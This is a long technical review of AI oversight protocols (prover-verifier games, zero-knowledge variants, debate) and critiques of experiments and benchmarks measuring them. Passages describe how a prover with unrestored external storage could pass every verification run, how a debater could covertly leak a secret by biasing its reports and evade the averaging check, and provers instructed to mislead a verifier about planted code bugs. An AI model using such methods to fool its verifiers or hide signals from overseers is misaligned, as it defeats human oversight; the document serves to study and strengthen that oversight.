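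As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and theirs did neither. They also selected 50 images whose majorities were clear enough to make the computation robust, so the results do not show how often real tasks would meet that condition.

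The provers in this experiment are programs that follow written instructions, not networks trained to persuade. The verifier is also a program, and the protocol fixes its questions. The reported runs used honest provers, so they did not test the protection against cheating, which rests on the mathematical proof. The experiment also does not test whether a network could learn to use restoring well, and none of Hammond and Adam-Day's protocols lets the verifier use it.

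If a language model keeps no state outside its conversation, the verifier could easily return it to an earlier state by resending the same conversation with the same random numbers and a different last question. A nip verifier could then compare answers without a second prover, although the restored model would still have the same blind spots.

The guarantee fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier does not restore. In the colouring example, a prover that could write to an outside file would record that it had called A red, read the file after the restoration and call D some other colour, so it would pass every run. A language model working as an agent may have files, a database or contact with other agents, and the verifier would have to restore or cut off all of them before each question.

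## Limiting what the verifier learns through zero knowledge

The protocols described so far put no limit on what the verifier may learn from the prover. A verifier that asks why a program is correct may become better at writing such programs itself. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined this property in their 1985 paper, and Hammond and Adam-Day turned it into a training objective.

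### Transcripts that anyone could have written

A protocol is zero-knowledge if a weak agent, called the simulator, can produce transcripts with the same distribution as the real conversations without talking to the prover. The verifier could then have produced these transcripts alone, so the prover has given it nothing new.

A prover that shows two graphs to be isomorphic by sending the renaming fails this test, because a weak agent may be unable to find the renaming. A classical protocol avoids sending it:

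1. The prover shuffles the labels of graph 1 at random and sends the result, H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for the renaming that turns either graph 1 or graph 2 into H.
3. The prover sends that renaming, and the verifier checks it.

If the graphs are isomorphic, the prover can always answer. If they are not, H matches at most one of them, so a cheating prover fails at least half the time. A simulator can produce the same transcript by tossing the coin first, then shuffling the chosen graph to get H and recording the shuffle. If a dishonest verifier chooses its question after looking at H, the simulator guesses the question in advance and restarts the round whenever the guess is wrong, which takes two attempts on average.

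The definition has to cover dishonest verifiers. In the coin-tossing conversation from the first section, a verifier that follows the rules already knows the answer to its own question and learns nothing from the reply. But a dishonest verifier could send a graph it found elsewhere, and the prover would reveal which of the two original graphs it matches.

For a transcript m, let P(m) be its probability in the real conversation and P′(m) its probability under the simulator. The distance between the two distributions is

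½ Σ |P(m) − P′(m)|,

where the sum runs over all transcripts. Suppose there are only two possible transcripts. The real conversation produces them 70% and 30% of the time, and the simulator produces each half the time. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.2. Someone who sees one transcript, equally likely to be real or simulated, can then identify its origin at most 60% of the time.

A proof system is ε_k-zero-knowledge if every verifier has a simulator that stays within a distance of ε_k on every true claim. This protects the prover from all verifiers, just as soundness protects the verifier from all provers.

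### How zk-nip rewards secrecy

The zk-nip protocol adds two agents to nip. One is a second verifier, the extractor, which questions the prover to obtain knowledge. The other is a simulator that imitates the extractor's conversations. Both receive the correct answer, since the prover is allowed to reveal that. Let D be the distance between the real and simulated transcripts on the input where it is largest. The losses are:

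- Deciding verifier: W₁ + W₀
- Prover: W₁ − W₀ + D
- Extractor: −D
- Simulator: D

W₁ and W₀ are the worst-case errors from nip. The extractor is trained to find questions whose answers the simulator cannot imitate, and the prover is trained to avoid giving such answers. The zero-knowledge condition is slightly stronger than the classical one because D covers false claims as well as true ones.

The prover's loss cannot simply add leakage to the terms for the verifier's errors, because the prover could then lower its loss by always sending the same message, which leaks nothing but also provides no evidence. Suppose a prover leaks 0.9 and the deciding verifier's errors are 0.5 on true claims and 0.3 on false ones. The system is valid, and the prover's loss is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.9, or 1.1. If the prover always sends the same message and the verifier rejects it, the errors become 1 and 0, the leakage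 becomes 0, and the prover's loss drops to 1. Minimizing this loss would therefore favor a prover that makes the system invalid.

Hammond and Adam-Day avoid this by ranking the prover's aims. The prover first minimises W₁ − W₀, then chooses the strategy with the smallest D among those that do equally well. They say that a simple change to standard reinforcement-learning methods can handle this ranking.

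### Theorem 12 and its assumptions

Theorem 12 states that, for problems with a valid ε_k-zero-knowledge proof system, agents form such a system if they reach an approximate equilibrium of zk-nip in which the deciding verifier commits first and the prover second. Unlike Theorem 8, it holds in only one direction, because a valid zero-knowledge system need not be an equilibrium. One reason is that the classical definition doesn't limit what a prover leaks when the claim is false, whereas zk-nip penalises such leaks.

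Even this direction depends on an assumption about the deciding verifier, whose loss does not include D. On graph isomorphism, that verifier could demand the full renaming and reject anything else. It would then make no errors, so changing its strategy could not lower its loss, and the prover would have to comply because validity comes first. This equilibrium leaks the renaming, although the problem has a protocol that leaks nothing. In a footnote to the proof, Hammond and Adam-Day assume that the verifier breaks ties in the prover's favour. For the theorem to hold here, a "tie" must include every strategy within the verifier's tolerance, since the zero-knowledge protocol always has a small soundness error. The losses would not train a network to break ties this way. A designer could also add D to the deciding verifier's loss, ranked below its errors.

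The simulator also has to move after the extractor. Suppose the prover always sends the same message and the extractor can open with question A or question B. Once the simulator has learned to imitate the extractor's choice, D is 0. The extractor can then switch questions and raise D to 1 until the simulator catches up, even though the prover has revealed nothing. Hammond and Adam-Day note that, strictly speaking, the extractor should commit first, but they treat a Nash equilibrium between the two as sufficient because one agent's gain is the other's loss. This example has no Nash equilibrium, so the simulator does have to move last.

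Hammond and Adam-Day also list a version with two provers and three verifiers, zk-mnip, but they give no losses, theorem or experiment for it. Their table places zk-nip in PSPACE, like nip, but complexity theorists expect that a single prover can keep ε_k negligible for far fewer problems than PSPACE contains. To cover all of PSPACE, cryptographers relax the definition so that the simulator only has to fool observers with limited computing power. Ben-Or and colleagues showed in 1988 that this relaxation is unnecessary with two isolated provers, which is a good reason to want zk-mnip.

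### The measurement on graphs

Hammond and Adam-Day measured leakage on the small graphs described earlier. They trained zk-nip with different weights on D in the prover's loss, then compared how probable message sequences were in the extractor's conversations and under the simulator. The mean difference tended to fall as the weight rose. They suggest that training with a larger weight leads to an equilibrium with less leakage.

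The penalty seems to have changed the prover's behaviour, but the result is weak evidence of zero knowledge. Zero knowledge is defined for the worst input and the best possible extractor, while the experiment averaged over sequences and used the extractor that training produced. Measured leakage is too low when the extractor is poor and too high when the simulator is poor.

The proof also requires the terms to be ranked, whereas varying a weight means adding them together. The prover may have leaked less at high weights because it had become less helpful. The plot can't rule this out because it shows leakage at each weight but not the deciding verifier's accuracy.

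Hammond and Adam-Day report no leakage results for language models. Their transcripts from the code task cover adp, debate, mac, nip and mnip, but neither zero-knowledge variant. In their conference slides, they list new training algorithms, tasks, protocols and larger scale as next steps, but do not mention zero knowledge.

Simulating the prover would be much harder in natural language, because small differences accumulate over a long text. Suppose the prover makes 400 independent choices between two equally likely words, and the simulator picks the first word 55% of the time. The distance for one choice is only 0.05, but for the whole transcript it is about 0.68. A prover that reveals nothing of interest could therefore still receive a large penalty because the simulator does not quite match its style.

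### Whether an overseer would want it

Hammond and Adam-Day imagine a future in which many AI systems question one another. The owner of a model may want to stop others from copying it through repeated queries. A system's answers might also contain private information or give the questioner a dangerous new ability.

Zero knowledge only partly serves these purposes, because the verifier still learns the answer. Someone can copy a classifier by training on its answers alone. Dangerous knowledge can also leak through answers, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one recipe among about a million. The prover's owner would therefore also have to limit which questions others may ask and how many.

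The larger objection is that an overseer usually wants to learn more than the verdict. An overseer who rejects a program wants to know where the bug is, and may have to maintain any program they accept. The mac protocol aims for messages that explain the verdict, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained provers to write solutions that people could follow. A penalty on everything beyond the verdict works against both aims. It could also prevent a weak verifier from improving. Hammond and Adam-Day observe that zero knowledge suggests a fundamental limit on how much an agent can learn from a more powerful one.

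Zero knowledge suits two parties with competing interests, such as a company and an outside auditor, better than it suits a developer overseeing its own model. The developer can reasonably start with nip or mnip and add zero knowledge only if the verifier, or someone reading its transcripts, should not learn what the prover knows.

### What an honest debater can disclose

In zk-nip, the extractor tries to draw information out of the prover, but a prover may also volunteer information for its own reasons. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do so truthfully while choosing evidence that points to neglected maintenance, which the judge was not asked to consider.

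Even a correct answer can carry such information. In another of their examples, a program has to return any marked item from a list, and three quarters of the marked items are in one half of the list. A random search always returns a correct item, and its average running time is the same whichever half has more. But the item comes from the fuller half 75% of the time. If each half was equally likely to be the fuller one, the answer reveals about 0.19 bits about which it was.

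Their theorems concern a version of doubly efficient debate. One debater works through a T-step computation and reports, for each step, the probability that the next bit is 1. Both debaters contribute to a random number that determines the bit. If the other debater disputes a report, the verifier checks that step by sampling it repeatedly.

Suppose the debater knows a secret yes-or-no fact. It adds a small amount Δ to every report if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. Holland and colleagues prove two things about this strategy:

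- If Δ is below 1/(16d), the debater's chance of winning against an honest opponent stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the computation's true probability of outputting 1. The number d is at least 150, and is larger for computations whose output is more sensitive to small errors.
- The information disclosed grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, until it reaches a fixed share of what there is to know. This result assumes that no step is close to certain and that the fact is uncertain beforehand.

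The permitted bias is at most 1/2,400, so the bits alone disclose the fact only over a long computation. With a Δ of 0.0004 and steps that would otherwise be fair coin tosses, a reader who knew the unbiased probabilities would need about 1.6 million steps to guess the fact correctly 84% of the time. A dispute can disclose it much faster, because the verifier then sees the reported number. An honest report based on R samples is a whole number divided by R. Adding Δ to it can give a value that subtracting Δ never could, so one report can reveal the fact.

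As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let the opponent challenge the average error over the last W steps. Averaging mostly cancels random errors but leaves a constant bias intact. An unbiased debater with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, but a debater whose bias is at least 1/(d√W) wins with probability at most 1/150. To detect the biases that were safe before, W has to exceed 256, and the verifier must then sample every step in the window instead of one. Halving the detectable bias requires a window four times as long.

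The check is also easy to evade. A debater could add Δ on odd steps and subtract it on even ones, reversing the pattern to signal the opposite fact, and the average error would stay near zero. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied and does not make transcripts confidential. Their results are purely theoretical, so they do not show whether trained debaters would learn to signal in this way. The zero-knowledge condition would rule out such signals if a weak agent could not work out the fact from the input, because a simulator could not reproduce the pattern.

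### Proofs that a model ran as stated

Cryptographers also use zero-knowledge proofs to check AI companies' claims about their models. A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output, and a proof of training shows that a company trained a model as it claims. In both kinds of proof, the prover and verifier follow fixed mathematical rules, so neither has to be trained.

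Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove something narrower than a whole training run, namely how well the finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word.
2. The company sends a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them.
3. The auditor chooses the test text.
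4. The company runs the model on the text and sends the score with a proof that the committed weights produce it.

The order matters because a company that saw the text first could train the model on it. The auditor learns the score but not the weights or the model's internal calculations. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and the auditor can check a proof in under half a second. These times cover the main operations of the network on sequences of 512 tokens. Proving every training step would take far longer. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes per training step for a much smaller image network.

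The guarantee is much stronger than any known for zk-nip, because it holds against every cheating prover with realistic computing power. But it applies only to claims about an exact calculation. A learned verifier has to judge whether a program matches its description, and a proof that a certain model wrote the program does not show that.

The two kinds of proof could work together. A learned verifier may be reliable only against provers like those it trained with, and a user who receives answers over the internet cannot normally tell which model wrote them. A proof of inference could show that the answers came from the model the verifier trained with.

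## Language models checking code under each protocol

The graph task had a short solution that suited nip, but no such solution is known for checking code. In their second experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day had language models use adp, mac, debate, nip and mnip to judge whether programs match their English descriptions, with a solo verifier as the baseline.

### Programs with planted bugs

The programs come from APPS (Automated Programming Progress Standard), a public collection of 10,000 programming problems in English, with human-written solutions and test cases. The problems average 293 words and range from introductory exercises to competition questions. Hammond and Adam-Day used 4,877 of them and paired each with two programs, one correct and one with a bug. They set aside a tenth of the resulting 9,754 programs for testing.

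GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, inserted the bugs. It was instructed to change a correct solution so that it failed on a small fraction of inputs, and to make the error as hard to spot as possible. An altered program entered the dataset only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one test. The altered programs differed from the originals by a median of seven characters.

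Hammond and Adam-Day print an even smaller example. The program reads a network of points joined by one-way links and gives each point a level, normally one higher than that of the point leading to it. After level 3, the count goes back to 1. The program then prints the points at level 3. The bug changes a 4 to a 5, so the count goes up to 4 before it restarts. On a simple chain of five points, both versions print only the third point. On a chain of six, the correct version also prints the sixth, but the buggy one does not. Someone testing a few small examples by hand could easily miss the bug.

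Planted bugs make the labels reliable, but they may also leave traces. One model wrote all of them, so a verifier might learn to recognize patterns in that model's bugs, such as a number that looks slightly out of place, without getting better at checking programs in general. APPS had also been public since 2021. If the models were trained on the original solutions, they could spot a bug because the code differs slightly from the version they were trained on.

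### Instructions and training

GPT-4o played the provers, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, played the verifier. Messages could be at most 150 words. The prover's instructions described the exercise as a test of a new AI agent. They told the prover to keep arguing for its assigned verdict "no matter what", since only this would make the verifier robust. They also said it would be rewarded if the verifier gave that verdict. In nip, the assigned verdict was always acceptance. In debate, one prover argued for acceptance and the other for rejection.

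The verifier was told that half the programs had a bug and that the expert it was questioning would argue for acceptance either way. When it was ready to decide, it had to write only "accept" or "reject", so, unlike most current models, it could not reason in writing before its verdict.

Hammond and Adam-Day trained both models by expert iteration, in eight rounds:

1. The models run the protocol on a tenth of the data.
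2. Each model's training set gains the rollouts in which that model earned a reward.
3. Fine-tuning starts again from the original models, using everything collected so far.
4. The new models play the next round.

The nip prover gets a reward whenever the verifier accepts, so it learns from successfully defending buggy programs as well as correct ones.

These rewards score each verdict separately as right or wrong. They don't use the worst-case losses behind Theorem 8, and neither model commits to a strategy before the other. The experiment is best understood as comparing ways to organise a conversation under a fixed training method.

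### A debate about medians

In one of the printed debates, from before training, the verifier checks a program that has to print N distinct integers. The mean of the medians of every contiguous sublist must lie between N − 1 and N + 1. According to the provers, the program starts at N and works outwards, printing N, N + 1, N − 1, N + 2 and so on.

The verifier asked each prover one question in each of three rounds. The prover arguing for rejection began by objecting that the program never calculates a median, so nothing guarantees the result. This is a weak argument, because a program can print a list with a certain property without testing for it. For example, a program that has to print an even number can print 4. The prover arguing for acceptance said that numbers spread evenly around N should have medians close to N, which is plausible but not a proof.

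In the last round, the verifier asked the first prover for a case where the mean might fall outside the range. The prover offered N = 4, for which the program might print 4, 5, 3, 6. It listed the medians of all ten stretches but got one wrong and never calculated their mean. The correct mean is 4.45, which is within the required range of 3 to 5, so the program works in this case. The other prover admitted that the risks were "minimal but not entirely nullified". The verifier rejected the program.

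Hammond and Adam-Day don't print the program or its label, so the rejection may have been right for some other reason. The run still shows a gap in the protocol as they implemented it. Irving and colleagues built debate on the idea that a lie is harder to tell than to refute, but here one prover gave the false counterexample in the last round, when the other had no turn left to refute it by adding up ten numbers. In both printed debates, the provers respond only to the verifier and not to each other's arguments.

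In the printed debate from after training, the program was supposed to count distinct sets of questions. When the verifier asked whether it might still give the wrong count in some cases, the prover defending the program conceded that it could undercount. A prover determined to mislead would have denied this. Hammond and Adam-Day used GPT-4o-mini to judge, for every transcript, whether the provers had stuck to their roles, so they evidently considered this a possible problem. If GPT-4o doesn't try hard enough to mislead the verifier, all the protocols will look safer in this experiment than they would with a prover that never concedes a point.

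### Accuracy and the kinds of mistake

After ordinary expert iteration, every protocol did modestly better than the solo verifier on the test programs. The gains were largest for nip and mnip, at "around 11%". Hammond and Adam-Day do not say whether they mean percentage points. If the solo verifier were right 60% of the time, an 11-point gain would bring it to 71%, and an 11% relative gain to about 67%. An accuracy near 70% on roughly 975 test programs has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so either gain would be well beyond chance, but a difference of a point or two between nip and mnip could be due to chance.

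Accuracy doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a verifier makes. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts. The debate and solo verifiers had high precision relative to their recall. They accepted few programs and rejected many correct ones. The nip and mnip verifiers rejected fewer correct programs than the others.

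Hammond and Adam-Day add that nip and mnip kept a high true positive rate, but this is the same finding, because the shares of correct programs accepted and rejected add up to 1. Both shares describe completeness. Soundness depends on the share of buggy programs accepted, which their discussion leaves out and which can differ considerably from what the accuracy suggests. For example, a verifier with 80% recall and 75% precision accepts about 27% of the buggy programs, while one with 40% recall and 80% precision accepts only 10%. The first has an accuracy of about 77% and the second 65%, yet someone worried about sabotage might prefer the second.

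Part of nip's advantage preceded training. Untrained verifiers were more accurate with GPT-4o as a prover than without a prover at all three difficulty levels, although accuracy fell as the problems got harder. The 11% therefore doesn't measure how much verifiers gained by learning what to ask.

The comparison with adp is more useful for judging whether questions help, since the adp verifier also reads an argument by GPT-4o. The larger gain from nip suggests that they do, but nip also gives the verifier more to read. In the printed runs, an adp verifier received one message, while the nip and mnip verifiers each received four replies, with mnip's coming from two provers over two rounds. The equal number of replies could help explain why nip and mnip did about equally well. A version of adp with one 600-word message, or a solo verifier that could write out its own reasoning at the same length,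 would have separated the effect of asking questions from the effect of reading more.

### Why debate leaned towards rejection

Hammond and Adam-Day attribute debate's weaker result to a verifier that rejected too often. Their leading hypothesis is that the prover arguing for rejection has the easier job, because it only has to persuade the verifier that one line contains a bug. The prover arguing for acceptance has to defend every line. It can rarely remove every doubt in 150 words, and a single remaining doubt is enough for the verifier to reject.

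In principle, this inequality should make debate work well. If a program is wrong, the prover arguing for rejection can name an input on which the program fails. If the program is correct, no such input exists, and a verifier that requires one before rejecting will accept. But the verifier must be able to check the example. In the debate about medians it did not check it, and a false counterexample was as effective as a real one. The bias seems to arise because the task is unequal and the verifier cannot tell a demonstrated bug from an alleged one.

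Assigning the provers sides may have made this worse. Irving and colleagues let both provers give the same answer, but here one prover had to argue against every correct program. Hammond and Adam-Day list a variant in which the provers choose their own sides, but they did not test it.

The rejecting prover cannot be the only cause, though, because the solo verifier was also reluctant to accept programs, even after extensive changes to its prompt. GPT-4o-mini apparently started with a bias towards rejection, at least when told that a program was as likely as not to contain a subtle bug. A debate gives such a verifier more reasons to reject, whereas in nip and mnip every prover argues for acceptance, which counters the bias.

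Some of the gains from nip and mnip may therefore come from the prover making the verifier more willing to accept programs, without helping it tell correct ones from buggy ones. Suppose a solo verifier accepts 30% of correct programs and 10% of buggy ones, for an accuracy of 60%. Suppose also that its impressions of correct and buggy programs follow bell curves with the same spread but a higher average for correct programs. A prover that gives no useful information but makes the verifier more willing to accept could lead it to accept about 65% of correct programs and 35% of buggy ones, which would raise its accuracy to 65%.

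The adp prover also argued for acceptance, but adp gained less than nip. This suggests that encouragement isn't the whole explanation, unless four encouraging replies have more effect than one.

### How expert iteration entrenched the bias

Training then amplified the verifier's initial bias. Expert iteration keeps only the rollouts with correct verdicts, and a verifier that mostly rejects is mostly right about buggy programs. If the verifier that accepts 30% of correct programs and 10% of buggy ones judges 100 of each, it correctly accepts 30 and correctly rejects 90. Three quarters of its training examples are therefore rejections, although half the programs were correct. Fine-tuning on these examples is likely to make it reject even more often, which would skew the next round's examples further.

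To stop this, Hammond and Adam-Day tried a "stabilised" form of expert iteration. They trained the provers as before but split the verifier's rollouts into two parts. In the first part, they kept only the rollouts with correct verdicts, as usual. In the second, they kept every rollout and replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label. The second part shrank steadily from 80% of the rollouts to 0%.

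The table shows what this would do to the first round of training for the verifier in the example.

| Scheme | Examples ending in "accept" | Examples ending in "reject" | Share ending in "accept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expert iteration | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Stabilised expert iteration | 86 | 98 | 47% |

The corrected labels also matter for difficult programs. Under ordinary expert iteration, a program that the verifier judges correctly 90% of the time enters the training set nine times as often as one it judges correctly 10% of the time, and a program it always gets wrong never enters. The method therefore trains the verifier least on the programs it judges worst, which is almost the opposite of what the theory of worst-case loss requires. With corrected labels, the programs it misjudges enter the training set too.

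However, the scheme replaces only the verdict in a conversation, so the verifier also learns to imitate questions that led it to the wrong answer. It learns well which verdict should follow a given conversation, but learns poorly what to ask. The solo verifier asks no questions, so it avoids this problem, and its training is close to ordinary supervised training on labelled programs.

### How much of the advantage remains

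The stabilised scheme greatly reduced the drift towards rejection. It also made the solo verifier much more accurate, which Hammond and Adam-Day attribute to the similarity to supervised training. The protocols' mean accuracies changed only slightly; some, including debate's, rose and others fell.

This weakens the main result, because the 11% advantage was measured against a solo verifier that ordinary expert iteration had trained badly. Better training raised the solo verifier's accuracy a lot but did not do the same for the protocols on average, so the gap must have shrunk. Hammond and Adam-Day do not claim in their discussion that the protocols still beat the solo verifier on mean accuracy under the stabilised scheme. A developer who has several thousand labelled programs should therefore try plain supervised training of the verifier before building a protocol around it.

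The evidence for the protocols is stronger on consistent failures. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each trained system ten times on every test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong all ten times. After ordinary training, most protocols had a much smaller share of these failures than the solo verifier, and mnip had the smallest. The stabilised scheme reduced the share for every protocol, and debate did particularly well.

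These shares reflect a split in the solo verifier's results. After training under either scheme, it judged some programs correctly nearly every time and misjudged the others nearly every time. Under every protocol except stabilised debate, results for individual programs stayed about as spread out as before training. Stabilised debate began with a split like the solo verifier's and lost it during training.

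A lower share of consistent failures, however, may mean either that the conversation helps the verifier with programs it would otherwise misjudge or just that it makes the verdict more variable. Suppose one verifier is right 65% of the time on every program, and another is always right on 65% of programs and always wrong on the rest. Both have the same accuracy, but the first fails all ten runs on about 0.003% of programs and the second on 35%. A verifier that tosses a coin would also do well on this measure, at about 0.1%. Conversations differ from run to run, and a second prover adds more that can differ, so variation alone may explain some of mnip's lead.

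In their 2025 conference slides, Hammond and Adam-Day summarise both experiments by saying the new protocols perform "favourably (and more robustly)". On code, this summary fits the results of ordinary expert iteration. It is harder to defend as a ranking after stabilised training, because debate, an older protocol, stood out in the worst case.

### What ten failures imply about validity

Theorem 8 links a successful nip system to low error on every input, so the count of consistent failures is the result in this experiment closest to the theory. If the verifier's true error probability on a program were 0.74, the verifier would fail all ten times about 5% of the time. So ten failures on a program chosen in advance are good evidence that the error there is above 0.74.

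In a valid proof system, the completeness and soundness errors must sum to less than 1. One correct program that the verifier rejects with probability above 0.74 and one buggy program that it accepts with probability above 0.74 bring the sum above 1.48, which is enough to show that the trained system is not valid, however good its average performance. Given the correct program alone, the system could be valid only if the verifier accepted every buggy program with probability below 0.26, whatever the prover said.

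If the verifier had an error rate of exactly one half on each of the roughly 975 test programs, about one program would still show ten failures by chance. A single case picked out afterwards is therefore weak evidence, but chance could not produce a share of several percent. Hammond and Adam-Day do not separate failures on correct programs from failures on buggy ones. However, only a very lopsided verifier would fail consistently on just one kind, so it is unlikely that any trained system with a substantial share of failures was valid.

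A majority vote over repeated runs cannot fix a system of this kind, because it makes a wrong verdict more likely on programs that the verifier usually misjudges. Voting would help on programs that the verifier usually judges correctly. If each run is right 70% of the time, for example, a majority of 21 runs is right about 97% of the time. The protocols could benefit more than the solo verifier, whose repeated verdicts rarely differ. The ten rollouts per program would have allowed a direct test of voting, but the reported accuracies are means over single runs.

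The measured failures also give only a lower bound on the soundness error, because they come from the provers that trained alongside the verifier. A new prover might find arguments for buggy programs that are unlike any the verifier has seen. For code, Hammond and Adam-Day do not report the frozen-verifier test that Anil and colleagues used.

### Limits of the experiment

The results concern one task and one pair of models from 2024. Current models are far better at programming, but a stronger verifier and a stronger prover would have opposing effects, and a single pair is not enough to infer which would be larger. The framework also assumes that a prover could solve the problem itself, but Hammond and Adam-Day do not report how often GPT-4o could tell a buggy program from a correct one. If it often could not, some failures that look like successful deception were mistakes by a prover that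 had not noticed the bug.

Expert iteration is also a limited training method, because it trains only on successful rollouts and never directly penalizes a verifier for the question or verdict that made a rollout fail. Reinforcement learning can do this, and Hammond and Adam-Day say it would bring the experiment closer to their theory. The protocols' ranking might well change again under another algorithm, given how much the results for the solo verifier and debate changed when wrong verdicts were treated differently.

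The verifier also could not run the code, which is an artificial handicap, since the experimenters themselves confirmed the bugs by checking that the programs failed a test. Running code would probably help debate the most. The prover arguing for rejection would have to name an input, the verifier would run the program on it, and the provers could then argue only about what the output should have been. In the debate about medians, the verifier could have run the program with N set to 4, calculated the mean of the medians, and seen that the objection was false.

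## Benchmarks and measures for comparing protocols

On the code task, nip and mnip had the highest mean accuracy after ordinary training, while debate stood out on consistent failures after stabilised training. The ranking depended on both the protocols and how Hammond and Adam-Day trained and scored the verifiers. Other researchers have since proposed tasks and measures that could make such comparisons fairer.

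### What a fair comparison needs

A researcher can score a verifier only on claims whose truth is already known. Programs with test cases are a natural choice, but some buggy programs pass weak tests and are labeled correct. These label errors distort worst-case measures most. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect verifier still scores 98% accuracy but appears to fail in every run on the mislabeled 2%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses competition problems with extra test cases, which reduce these errors. It also uses ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which an answer is right only if it matches a hidden grid exactly.

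The prover must also be more capable than the verifier. Elasky and colleagues checked this by having each model solve the problems alone. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The gap was much smaller on code, where Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%. But checking answers is a different skill from finding them, and a verifier has to check. In these experiments, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with each proposed answer. The critic's advantage over the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones predicted whether the critic would help, while the judge's solve rate did not. A benchmark should therefore measure how well both models check answers.

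Each protocol should get the same labelled examples, the same amount of training and a similar budget of text for the verifier to read. Otherwise a protocol can look better just because its conversations are longer. The solo verifier needs equal treatment too, including room to write out its reasoning. Elasky and colleagues also compared protocols only on questions that every protocol had completed, because a protocol that often failed to complete hard questions could otherwise seem more accurate than it was.

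Finally, testing soundness requires some provers to argue for false claims. In the experiments by Sedoc and colleagues, the prover gave its own best answer, so the results do not show how often the verifier would accept an answer from a prover trying to mislead it.

Making provers lie can also distort a comparison. A common baseline is consultancy, in which the judge hears from one expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A protocol can beat such a baseline just by letting the judge hear both sides. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting both experts argue for what they believed. But a reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the study, objected that this was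 a grader with extra help and not an adversarial debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also starts from answers that the experts reach independently, although its debaters then defend fixed, opposing positions. Letting experts choose their own side tests how a protocol works with today's fairly honest models, but testing soundness requires some experts that lie.

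### Equal accuracy, unequal failures

Suppose we run two protocols many times on each of the same ten claims, five true and five false. Under protocol A, the verifier is wrong 20% of the time on every claim. Under protocol B, it is wrong 5% of the time on eight claims and 80% of the time on the other two, one true and one false.

| Measure | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 80% | 80% |
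| Highest error on a true claim plus highest error on a false claim | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Expected share of claims wrong in all ten of ten runs | almost 0% | 2% |
| Expected share of claims wrong in at least six of ten runs | 0.6% | 19% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over 21 runs | 99.9% | 80% |

If no prover could mislead the verifier more than those tested, protocol A would be valid and protocol B would not. A count of the claims that the verifier gets wrong in all ten runs, like Hammond and Adam-Day's, would show that B is worse, but it would include only about a tenth of the claims that the verifier usually gets wrong under B. A count of the claims that it gets wrong in most runs would include nearly all of them, without any more runs.

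Accuracy is also misleading when most claims are true. If Qwen3.5-122B's answers are right 73.7% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is 73.7% accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The F1 score for a class is 2PR/(P + R), where P and R are the judge's precision and recall for that class. In this example, the judge that accepts every answer would have a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

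But macro-F1 can give different scores to judges that are equally useless, as the same reader pointed out. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a judge that accepts at random half the time gets 0.50, while one that accepts at random 90% of the time gets 0.40. Reporting the percentages of right and wrong answers accepted is clearer. Both percentages are 50% for the first judge and 90% for the second, which shows that neither judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues also report the two kinds of error. For the three pairs of models where debate helped, it cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the rejection of right ones.

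### The agent score difference

Judge accuracy also depends on how often the expert lies. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the expert picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. The judge would therefore be very accurate, even though OpenTrust provides no oversight and would fail completely if the expert lied.

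Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), measures how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Each question needs two runs. Let p_T be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p_F the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an agent has argued for that instead. Then

ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

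If p_T is 0.8 and p_F is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. Under OpenTrust, both are 1 and the ASD is 0.

In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of the score without logarithms, which avoids infinite values when a probability is zero. Their printed formula simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F). They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong answer to each. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the experts were two Claude 3.5 models, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek V3.

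| Protocol | What the judge gets | ASD | Mean probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive judge | The question only | 1.235 | 81% |
| Propaganda | One argument from one expert | 1.229 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | One expert it can question | 0.283 to 0.367 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate, four versions | Two opposing experts | 1.366 to 1.423 | 84% to 86% |

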